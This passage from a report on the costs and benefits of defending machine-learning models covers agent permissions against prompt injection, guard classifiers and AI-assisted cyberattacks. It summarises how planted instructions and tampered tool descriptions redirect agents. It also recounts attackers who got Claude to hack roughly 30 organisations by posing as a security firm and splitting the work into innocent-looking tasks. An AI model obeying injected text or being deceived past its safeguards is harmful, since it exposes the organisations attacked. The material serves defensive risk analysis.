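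A fixed rule, such as requiring a person to approve any refund over $100, limits the loss even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. Raff and colleagues advise anyone writing a rule to ask how somebody would get round it, which is easier to work out for a rule than for a model. Cylance's list of trusted software was a fixed rule that could be bypassed.

Retraining shortens the useful life of an attack. If an attack takes two weeks to build, the attacker can use it for up to 11 weeks against a model that is retrained every quarter, but for only about two weeks against one retrained every month. Raff and colleagues expect even quarterly retraining to help a great deal, because attacks do much worse when the attacker's copy differs from the real model. That may be optimistic, because the strongest transfer attack that Fenaux and colleagues tested fooled ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers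 almost every time. A new version of the same network, trained on nearly the same data, could therefore be fooled by the same inputs. Retraining also gives attackers regular chances to poison the training data.

### Narrow permissions for AI agents

Permissions matter most for an agent that reads outside text, because they limit what a successful injection can do. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed and only 22% applied access rules consistently.

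Strict permissions can make an agent useless. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 existing defences and one new one on four sets of simulated tasks. One existing defence, Tool Filter, restricts the tools available to the agent. On DTap, a test covering 14 kinds of work, it cut the success rate of injections from 38.7% to 11.2%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 80.7% to 29.0%. On AgentDyn, where the agent has to change its plans as it learns more, Tool Filter stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks.

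Du and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, set limits for each task instead. Before the work starts, a language model turns the user's request into rules, such as a permitted email recipient or a maximum payment. The system also uses past runs of similar tasks to list the allowed tools and to set limits on actions and tokens that were enough for 95% of those runs. Ordinary software then checks every action and blocks any that breaks a rule or uses an unlisted tool. If the agent is only more active than usual, the software makes it reconsider. Counting actions catches attacks that look harmless one step at a time, such as a planted instruction to keep restarting a service that the agent is allowed to restart.

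The system reduced attack success on DTap to 16.5%, while the agent completed 80.4% of ordinary tasks. On the other three tests, attack success fell to 1.4% or less, and the change in ordinary task completion ranged from a five-point loss to a two-point gain. The rules in the user's request provided most of the protection on AgentDyn, cutting attack success from 53.7% to 9.1% by themselves. A company can therefore get much of the benefit by listing who may receive emails and how much the agent may spend.

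For the assistant that handles a million tasks a year, the DTap figures imply that Tool Filter would cause 517,000 extra failures, costing about $1 million, and would break even only at about 376 attacks a year. Du and colleagues' system would cause 3,000 extra failures and break even at three attacks a year, or at 18 if it actually lowered task success by two percentage points, which is within the margin of error. It also used a third more tokens on one group of tasks.

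These results probably overstate how well the new system would work in practice, because its past runs came from the same tests as its later tasks, and a real company's requests vary more. Attackers who knew how the system worked also did better. Their two automated methods succeeded 12.0% and 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for fixed attacks. Most of the automated attacks that succeeded exploited the descriptions of the agent's tools. Restoring trusted descriptions before each run cut both figures to 1.2%, so a company that connects outside plug-ins needs to check their descriptions too.

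### How much to spend

The best-known answer comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let L be the loss a firm would expect if every attack succeeded, already allowing for the chance that nobody attacks. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more, so that the expected loss is vL. Spending an amount I lowers the probability to S(I, v), and the net gain is

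(v − S(I, v))·L − I

The firm should spend until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb analysed two classes of function for S, where a and b measure how well the money works:

S = v/(aI + 1)^b and S = v^(aI + 1)

The power form can also be written v·e^(−kI), with k = a·ln(1/v). The best amount to spend is then ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL. The share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when x = e, and the same limit applies to the fraction form. The company that sells software to hospitals, with an expected loss of $37,000 a year, should therefore spend at most about $13,600.

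The ceiling is often far above the best amount to spend. At x = 20, where spending is very effective, the best amount is only 15% of the expected loss. In the power form, k also falls towards zero as v approaches 1, because spending does almost nothing to protect a system that attackers nearly always beat. Gordon and Loeb conclude that a firm should not necessarily spend the most on whatever is most vulnerable.

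The bound doesn't hold when protection comes as a single package, because the two classes assume that a firm can buy any amount of protection and that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. At an expected loss of $54,000 a year, the hospital supplier's protection was worth buying even though its $25,000 price was 46% of that loss.

Other functions break the bound as well. Shostack + Friends' *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006), a blog post, reports that Jan Willemson challenged the 37% figure at a workshop that summer. He constructed a case where the best spend is up to 50% of the expected loss and, under slightly looser assumptions, others where it is close to 100%. The 37% figure is a useful warning to a firm about to spend $100,000 a year on a $50,000 risk, but it cannot settle a close decision.

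### When the firm's own use of AI sets the risk

Gordon and Loeb take a firm's vulnerability as given. In Choi's model, the firm's own choices help to set it, because both AI use (α) and spending on AI-specific defence (d) enter the expected loss, α/(α + d)·λαθ. Starting from no defence, the first dollar of d reduces this loss by λθ dollars, the severity of a breach times the capability of the AI. If λθ is 1 or less, no AI-specific defence is worth buying, and the firm relies on its ordinary security. Above 1, the best spending is

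d = α·(√(λθ) − 1)

Spending therefore rises in proportion to AI use. If λθ is 4, the firm should match each unit of AI use with one unit of defence, which leaves a breach probability of one half. For a given extent of AI use, the best spending never exceeds 25% of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing on defence. The Gordon–Loeb ceiling also holds, because Choi's breach function is a special case of Gordon and Loeb's fraction form.

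A company can't multiply its own dollar losses by a capability score and compare the result with 1, because the threshold depends on the model's units. Choi sets the loss parameter λ by scaling IBM's 2024 breach costs so that the global average equals 1, which gives 0.71 for retail and 2.00 for healthcare. Choi uses these values only to rank industries. A company can instead estimate whether spending a small first sum on AI-specific defence would save more than that sum.

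In the model, using less AI is also a form of protection. At a capability of 2, a firm that ignored security would choose an AI use of 4, while the retailer chooses 2.62 and the healthcare firm 1.00. Use can also fall as AI improves. The healthcare firm's best level drops from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, and rises after that. This happens because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access. Narrow permissions break that link, so they can reduce a firm's losses and also let it use more AI.

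### Preventing attacks or repairing the damage

Neither model includes an attacker who reacts to the firm's spending. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) adds one. The defender moves first and chooses how fast to find flaws (m) and how fast to repair the system after a break-in (w). The attacker sees these choices, then decides how hard to search for a flaw. The attacker profits only if it finds the flaw first, and only until the defender repairs the system.

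Let G be the attacker's gain for each day that a flaw stays usable, r the rate at which a unit of effort finds flaws, and K the cost of that unit. A small first effort brings an expected gain of G·r/(m·w) per unit, so the attacker stays away when

m·w ≥ G·r/K

In their example, the right side is 4 and both of the defender's rates start at 1, so attacking is profitable. Doubling both rates or quadrupling either one would deter the attacker. Whether the defender should pay for that depends on prices. The table uses their invented units, in which a break-in costs the defender 8 per unit of time it lasts.

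| Price of faster discovery | Price of faster repair | Best choice | Chance of a break-in | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | Fund neither | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 6 | Discovery only | 33% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | Repair only | 36% | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Both, though attacks continue | 33% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2 | Enough of both to deter attacks | 0% | 0 |

When the defender funds both and attacks continue, cheaper repair shortens each break-in but doesn't change the chance of one. A firm that only counts incidents would miss that gain. Majumdar and Chavan did not fit their numbers to real attacks, so the table shows what kinds of choice exist, but not which one a given firm should make.

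The value of repair also depends on how many attacks each repair blocks. Suppose 1,000 working attacks fall into ten equal families, and each round of testing finds one of the 1,000 at random. Blocking only the attack found would take about 7,500 rounds on average to block all 1,000, while blocking its whole family would take about 29. Both figures assume that old repairs keep working and that no new attacks appear. The second assumption fails when an assistant gains new tools or reads longer documents.

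### Accepting the risk

If no control is worth its price, somebody has to accept the remaining risk. That should be the person who answers for the loss and has the authority to pay for preventing it. The data scientist who built the model is a poor choice, because they usually answer for its accuracy. The larger the worst plausible loss, the more senior the person should be. At the hospital supplier, the decision belongs with the board rather than a department head, because the expected loss of $37,000 a year includes a small chance of losing $20 million.

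The record should let a stranger check the decision. The lender's record might state that fraudsters could craft applications to fool the screening model, that the lender expects 10 to 100 attempts a year at $10,000 each, and where those figures come from. It would add that a robust model would cost $1.5 million a year in extra mistakes and break even at 163 attempts a year, that the lender already has an identity check, and that the head of lending accepts the remaining risk for 12 months. It should also say who else would lose money or privacy if the estimate is wrong.

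That last entry matters because a firm's calculation can leave out harm to other people. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, notes that the loss in that model is the loss to the firm. Choi lets e be the harm to outsiders as a share of the firm's own loss, and replaces λ with (1 + e)·λ in the calculation for society. If λθ is 0.8 and e is 0.5, the firm rationally buys no defence, although the figure for society is 1.2 and some defence would be worth having. Unless a law, a contract or a lawsuit makes the firm pay for the harm to outsiders, it has no financial reason to prevent that harm.

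Companies that accept the risk of theft because they expect to sue the thief may find it hard to win, according to *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), a survey of mainly US law. Copyright protects a model's code but not its function, so a reconstructed model probably doesn't infringe. Terms of service bind only the customers who agreed to them, so they may not help if a thief publishes the copy. Trade-secret law might protect a model, but the owner has to show that it took reasonable precautions. A company that records a decision to do nothing about theft could therefore weaken its case, and cheap measures such as query limits may be worth having for that reason alone.

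### Insuring it

Insurance passes part of c_a to an insurer but doesn't change the attack rate or the success rates. Many policies don't mention AI, so the insurer and the policyholder may dispute coverage after a loss. Some insurers have started to include AI explicitly, and others to exclude it. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals.

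Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI product performs worse than expected. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Some cyber insurers have added wording to their policies confirming that an attack through an AI system counts as a security failure.

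Which policy could help depends on the kind of loss. Cyber insurance normally pays for investigators, lawyers and customer notices after a leak of personal data, whether the data came from a model or a database. It often has a much lower limit for money stolen by deception, and it usually excludes the value of stolen intellectual property, so it does little for a company whose model is stolen. A company buying insurance against poor model performance should ask whether it covers failures caused by an attacker. An insurer may also refuse a claim if the company described its security controls inaccurately, so insurance rarely replaces those controls.

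A policy's limits matter as much as its exclusions. Suppose the hospital supplier buys a policy that pays up to $5 million for a leak after the supplier pays the first $250,000. On the supplier's own estimates of probability and loss, the policy would pay out about $19,500 a year on average. If the policy costs $30,000 a year, the supplier pays $10,500 more than the average payout in exchange for greater certainty, which is reasonable if a $2 million bill would hurt it badly. But after a $20 million leak, the supplier would still have to pay $15 million itself, which could close it.

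### Waiting

Raff and colleagues would consider delaying defence even against evasion. A company that waits avoids the accuracy penalty in the meantime, and that penalty tends to shrink, as it has on CIFAR-10. The company also learns which attacks it faces. Raff and colleagues argue that a defence designed for one specific problem can be stronger and cheaper than a general one. They cite two that worked for several years, one in image recognition and one in malware detection, both of which Raff helped to develop.

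The main cost of waiting is what the lender loses while it builds a robust model. Suppose it faces 50 attacks a year, a rate at which running a robust model would lose it about $1 million a year on net. If a fraud ring then raises the rate to 1,000 a year and the robust model takes six months to build, the lender loses about $3.9 million more in those months than it would have with the model already running. Keeping the model running just in case pays only if the chance of such a jump is above roughly 27% a year.

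The lender could also build and test the robust version but keep using the ordinary one. It would pay the $500,000 premium but avoid the $1.5 million in extra mistakes. If it could switch within two weeks, the robust version would pay for itself when the yearly chance of a jump was above about 14%.

Waiting is a much better option for evasion than for training-data extraction, because a company can stop evasion losses by replacing the model. Once customers have a model that has memorised patients' records, the supplier can't take the records back, and adding differential privacy means training again. The supplier therefore has to decide before release whether to use it.

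### Legal limits on acceptance

A company can't always consider only its own losses when it decides whether to accept a risk. Article 32 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, requires any organisation that handles personal data to take security measures appropriate to the risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation can take the state of the art and the cost into account, so it may turn down an expensive protection that would achieve little. The hospital's break-even probability was much lower when the patients' losses counted too, and that lower figure fits Article 32 better. Article 32 doesn't require a robust model, and restricting access or carefully removing records before training may be enough.

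Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. A company that builds such a system for its own use counts as its provider.

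These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and scoring people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 15 would not apply to a European lender's fraud detector, but it would apply to the model that decides whether a person gets a loan. The lender can still argue that an identity check makes a robust version of the loan model unnecessary, but it will need to have tested that claim by December 2027.

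## Four worked decisions and when to reopen them

One company can reasonably decide differently about each of its models. The four models below belong to an invented lender, and all figures in the table are illustrative. This lender is larger than the one in the earlier examples and makes smaller loans, so a successful fraud costs it $2,000 instead of $10,000. The calculations use the break-even rule, with a yearly probability q for the model that could leak records and an attack rate p for the others.

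| Model | Predictions a year | Cost of an ordinary error | Accuracy penalty | Likelihood of attack | Cost of a successful attack | Fall in attack success (s0 − s1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | 1 million | $1 | 3 points | p at most 0.001% | $1 | 0.92 |
| Scoring model | 200,000 | $5 | 2 points | q about 0.9% | $2 million | 0.80 |
| Chatbot | 5 million | $0.50 | 1 point | p = 0.5% | $0.20 | 0.40 |
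| Loan model | 1 million | $100 | 3 points | p = 0.3% | $2,000 | 0.92 or 0.42 |

### A demand forecast that nobody wants to fool

The lender has 500 branches, each open 2,000 hours a year, and uses a model to predict how busy each branch will be each hour. Its training data are public weather records, holiday dates and published pedestrian counts. Only branch managers see the forecasts, and a wrong one wastes about $1 of staff time.

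A robust version would make 1,000,000 × 0.03 = 30,000 more wrong forecasts a year, which would cost $30,000 plus the premium. No outsider gains from a wrong forecast, so attacks are unlikely, at most ten in a million predictions. Stopping 92% of those would save $9.20 a year. Each attack would have to cost about $3,300 to justify the robust version, and no branch loses that much by being one cashier short for an hour.

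Outsiders supply some of the data. Someone could break into the website that publishes the pedestrian counts and falsify them, much as in the oil-futures example from Marshall and colleagues. A few lines of ordinary code can catch this by rejecting any forecast that differs by more than half from the same hour last year. Theft is not a concern either, because a rival can download the same data. The lender should keep the ordinary model and record the reasons in a short note.

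### A scoring model that might leak

The scoring model estimates how likely each existing borrower is to miss a payment. The lender trained it on borrowers' bank statements, and only collections staff can use it. Outsiders gain nothing by fooling it, but somebody might recover details of the statements from the model. If adversarial training lowered accuracy by three points, it would cost 200,000 × 0.03 × $5 = $30,000 a year and leave a leak just as likely.

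Differentially private training does reduce the risk of a leak. It costs two points of accuracy, or 200,000 × 0.02 × $5 = $20,000 a year. The lender assumes that every extraction attempt would succeed against the ordinary model and one in five against the private one. Private training therefore removes 80% of a $2 million loss, or $1.6 million per attempt, and breaks even at

q = $20,000 / $1,600,000 = 1.25% a year

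If it also took $10,000 a year of extra computing and staff time, the break-even probability would be about 1.9%.

While the statements are in the lender's database, an intruder can take them from there and has no reason to try extracting them from the model. But the lender deletes statements after five years, and the model may still hold traces of them. The lender assigns a 60% weight to a yearly probability of 0.2%, 30% to 1% and 10% to 5%. The weighted average is 0.92%, so private training would save about $14,700 a year, which is $5,300 less than it costs.

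Because the margin is so thin, the lender should look more closely before rejecting private training. Suppose a leak would also do $1 million of harm to borrowers that the lender would never have to pay for. Counting that harm raises the loss to $3 million and lowers the break-even probability to 0.83%, which makes private training worth buying.

The lender could also reduce the accuracy it loses to private training. Raff and colleagues suggest grouping rare values into a single "other" category, because differential privacy works best when no record stands out. If the lender did this with unusual job titles and the accuracy penalty fell below about 1.5 points, private training would be worth its cost even counting only the lender's own losses. Showing staff a band from A to E instead of an exact probability would also give an attacker less information.

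### A chatbot that people attack every day

The chatbot answers questions about interest rates, fees and opening hours. All its information is on the lender's website, and it can only reply. Of its five million replies a year, 0.5%, or 25,000, are to people trying to make it swear or write a rude poem. Half of these attacks succeed, and each success costs about $0.20 in wasted computing and time spent on complaints.

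A guard that screens messages would cut the success rate of attacks to 10%. It would prevent 25,000 × 0.4 = 10,000 successful attacks and save $2,000. It would also wrongly refuse 1% of the 4,975,000 honest questions. Some of those customers would phone instead, at an average cost of $0.50 per refusal, or about $24,900 in total. Running the guard at 0.05 cents a reply would add $2,500. Overall, the lender would lose about $25,400 a year by defending the model it sees attacked most often. Attacks would have to reach about 6.5% of replies before the guard paid for itself.

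A more precise guard would come closer to breaking even. With a refusal rate of 0.05%, which Anthropic has reported for its newer classifiers, wrongful refusals would cost only about $1,200. The guard would still lose about $1,700 a year because of its running cost.

The weak point in this calculation is the $0.20 cost per successful attack, which leaves out the rare reply that ends up in the news. If one successful attack in 100,000 made the news and cost the lender $250,000 in lost business, the average cost of a success would rise by $2.50. The guard would then save about $27,000 a year, roughly what it costs. With 12,500 successes a year, that means one such incident about every eight years, which is plausible for a bank or a lender. Debating that probability would be more useful to its managers than debating the attack rate.

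### A loan model with real money behind it

The loan model decides a million applications a year. The lender believes that 0.3% of them, or 3,000, are fraudulent applications shaped to get past the model. Each one that succeeds costs the lender $2,000. A robust version would add ordinary errors, mostly refusals of good applicants, and each refusal would lose the lender $100 in profit.

If every attack fools the ordinary model and 8% fool the robust one, the robust model saves

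3,000 × 0.92 × $2,000 = $5.52 million

The extra errors cost

997,000 × 0.03 × $100 = $2.99 million

The robust model is ahead by about $2.53 million, or $2.03 million after a premium of $500,000. But half of the attacks might fail against the ordinary model. In that case s0 − s1 is only 0.42, the saving falls to $2.52 million, and the robust model falls behind by about $470,000 a year even before the premium.

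The lender should also price an identity check before choosing. It could check only applicants whose bank account is less than six months old, about a tenth of the total. It would select them by account age instead of the model's score because a well-made fraudulent application gets a good score. At $3 each, the checks cost $300,000, and the lender loses about another $100,000 when honest applicants give up. If the checked group includes 60% of the fraudsters and the check stops 80% of those, it prevents 1,440 attacks and saves $2.88 million, for a net gain of about $2.48 million.

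That is more than the robust model earns after its premium. Adding the robust model to the check would save 1,560 × 0.92 × $2,000 = $2.87 million on the remaining attacks, which is less than its extra errors cost. If half of all attacks fail against the ordinary model, the check alone still gains about $1 million a year. The lender can therefore choose the check without first determining how effective the robust model is.

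### Which estimates could change the decision

The next table changes one input at a time for the loan model without the identity check, starting from the case where the robust model is ahead by $2.53 million. Only the last row includes the premium.

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Gain from the robust model across the range | Robust model stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack rate (p) | 0.3% | 0.1% to 1% | −$1.2 million to $15.4 million | 0.16% |
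| Cost of a successful attack (c_a) | $2,000 | $500 to $10,000 | −$1.6 million to $24.6 million | $1,080 |
| Fall in attack success (s0 − s1) | 0.92 | 0.25 to 0.92 | −$1.5 million to $2.5 million | 0.50 |
| Accuracy penalty (z) | 3 points | 1.5 to 8 points | $4.0 million to −$2.5 million | 5.5 points |
| Cost of an ordinary error (c_n) | $100 | $50 to $300 | $4.0 million to −$3.5 million | $185 |
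| Premium (D) | $0 | $100,000 to $1 million | $2.4 million to $1.5 million | $2.5 million |

The attack rate, the cost of an attack and the fall in attack success are multiplied together, so the same percentage error in any of them has nearly the same effect. The decision changes if any one of them is about 46% lower than the lender thinks. The accuracy penalty and the cost of an ordinary error are also multiplied together, and the decision changes if either is about 85% higher than the lender thinks. At this volume, the premium hardly affects the decision.

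How much attention each input deserves therefore depends on how wrong its estimate could be. The lender can narrow most of these estimates using its own files. If it spent $200,000 checking 10,000 old loans and found 30 frauds of this kind, the attack rate would very probably lie between 0.20% and 0.43%, a range entirely above 0.16%. It can measure the accuracy penalty by running both models on last year's applications.

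The fall in attack success is harder to measure. The lender can run past frauds through both models, but its loss files contain only frauds that the ordinary model missed, so using those files alone would give an s0 of 100%. The lender should also include fraudulent applications that the ordinary model refused, as far as it can identify them.

Changing one input at a time can also make a decision look safer than it is. The robust model still saves more than it costs if the attack rate is 0.2% or if s0 − s1 is 0.7. But if both are true, it saves $2.8 million and costs $2.99 million.

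### Four mistakes and how to spot them

Adversarial training would defend the lender's scoring model against the wrong attack. Marshall and colleagues list different remedies for different attacks, including a minimum delay between queries against evasion, daily checks for unusual training data against poisoning, and differential privacy against membership inference. A proposal that names a defence but no attacker is a warning sign, and so is a test unrelated to the feared loss, such as measuring accuracy on altered inputs when the danger is a leak.

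Companies also count demonstrations as incidents, for example when they calculate an attack rate from the news stories that Marshall and colleagues advise collecting. Suppose the lender learns that 20 of 1,000 comparable companies had a model leak records last year. At that rate of 2%, private training is worth its cost. If researchers carried out 18 of those extractions with the companies' permission, the probability of a malicious one is 0.2%, and private training isn't worth its cost. The lender can check whether each entry includes a victim, a loss and somebody who meant to cause it.

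A third mistake is to ignore cheaper controls, which shows up as a business case that compares the robust model only with doing nothing. In that comparison, the loan model's robust version earns $2 million a year and looks like an easy decision. The identity check is missing because the team that wrote the case builds models and doesn't control how customers sign up.

Finally, companies treat the attack rate as fixed even though attackers react to the defence. The 12,500 successful attacks on the chatbot might come from 12,500 people who each kept trying until they succeeded, which takes an average of two attempts at a 50% success rate. With the guard, it would take ten. If nobody gave up, the lender would see 125,000 attacks and the same 12,500 successes, and the guard would have saved nothing. Some people would give up, so the saving is between zero and $2,000. An attack rate with no date,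 or the use of the same rate before and after a defence is added, suggests this mistake. So does a plan to remove a defence because attacks have stopped, since the defence may be the reason they stopped.

### Changes that should reopen the decision

New data can give a model something worth stealing. If the lender improved its demand forecast by training it on customers' card payments, the forecast would hold private records, and the lender would have to estimate q as it did for the scoring model. New data can also expose a model to attack through its training. Marshall and colleagues advise asking whether a company trains on user-supplied inputs, and the answer for the chatbot would become yes if the lender started retraining it on its conversations.

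Giving new people access to a model changes who can attack it. Suppose the lender lets 300 car dealers query the scoring model. It might now put 40% weight on a yearly probability of 5%, 40% on 1%, and 20% on 0.2%. The average rises from 0.92% to 2.4%, and private training saves about $39,000 a year at a cost of $20,000. A dealer could also build a public website on top of the model. Marshall and colleagues suggest finding out in advance whether partners could do this and how quickly the company could cut off their access.

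New permissions mostly change how much an attack costs the company. If the chatbot could grant a goodwill credit of $25, the guard would prevent 10,000 × $25 = $250,000 of losses, ten times what its wrongful refusals cost, even if attacks became no more frequent. The company could instead require a person to approve each credit. Choi uses the term "authority exposure" for an AI system's combined access to data, links to other systems and right to act. In a survey that Choi cites, 79% of organisations said that AI agents created access paths that were hard to monitor. A company may therefore overlook a new permission unless whoever grants it has to tell whoever accepted the risk.

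A first incident should change an estimate much more than a quiet year does. The lender can multiply the weight on each possible attack probability by the chance of what happened under that probability, then rescale the weights to total 100%. If somebody tried to extract records from the scoring model this year, the weights of 60%, 30% and 10% would become 13%, 33% and 54%, and the average probability would rise from 0.92% to 3.1%. Private training would then save about $49,000 a year. After a year without an attempt, the average would fall only to 0.90%, or by less if nobody had been reading the logs.

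### Evidence that AI makes attacks cheaper

Attacks can also become cheaper without any change at the company. In the earlier example of preparation costs, a criminal stayed away because preparing would have cost $50,000 and the attempts would have earned only $29,400. If AI tools cut the preparation cost to $20,000, the same criminal would make $9,400. The criminal would then no longer be like the attacker Raff and colleagues describe, who has better uses for their time, but like the one in Samsinger and colleagues' game, who always attacks.

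The best evidence of falling costs concerns break-ins to computer networks, not attacks on models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a security firm test defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. To find a flaw and exploit it, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. At the rate used earlier for a skilled person ($1,000 for two days), ten minutes cost about $10. The group relied mostly on freely available tools.

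Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic based these estimates on its own records, which outsiders cannot examine.

More cases followed in 2026. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, describes an attack on a software provider that exposed the data of about 200 of its customers. According to Hindustan Times' *Phishing, weapons and spying*, the attack took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The Tribune's *AI lowers barriers for sophisticated cyberattacks as hackers automate operations* (2026) reports that another group automatically rebuilt its hacking tools whenever security products detected them. Such automation would make frequent retraining a weaker defence. An attacker who could build an attack on a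 model in two days instead of two weeks would have about four weeks to use it before a monthly retraining, instead of two. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its cases were chosen as the most notable and are not typical, so they are weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured the change more systematically. It estimates how long a hacking task can be, measured by the time a human expert needs, for a model to succeed 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time for task length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, a rate that implies almost sixfold growth in a year. Two newer models then beat both trends. The estimates for the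 longest tasks are uncertain because only six tasks in the test take an expert eight hours or more.

In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost of a success fell 61%, from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

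A real attack would be harder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The $168 covers only computing, and a criminal would first have to obtain such a model without its safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects openly available models to reach this level during 2027. It advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

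Easier break-ins have two opposite effects on the case for a robust model. They make white-box attacks more practical, because more intruders can reach a model's parameters, but they also make the simpler thefts that Raff and colleagues expect intruders to prefer easier. If ordinary security is weakening, it may take longer for the model to become the easiest way in, as they expect it eventually will. The lender would then do better to protect the database behind its scoring model than the model itself.

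That reasoning doesn't apply to the loan model, because a fraudster can attack it through the application form without a break-in. AI that can write hundreds of plausible applications, with matching documents, lowers the cost of each attempt. No public measurement shows how much this has raised attack rates on lenders, so the lender has to track its own, and it can start with the models that have the least room for error.

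| Model | Current estimate | Protection pays above | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | At most 0.001% of predictions | 3.2% | More than 3,000 times |
| Chatbot | 0.5% of replies | 6.5% | 13 times |
| Scoring model | 0.92% a year | 1.25% a year | 1.4 times |
| Loan model behind the identity check, with a $500,000 premium | 0.156% of applications | 0.19% | 1.2 times |

The lender could check a fresh sample of loans every quarter and review the scoring model every six months. The chatbot needs a new decision when its permissions change, and otherwise once a year. The decision on the forecast can wait until somebody wants to train it on different data.
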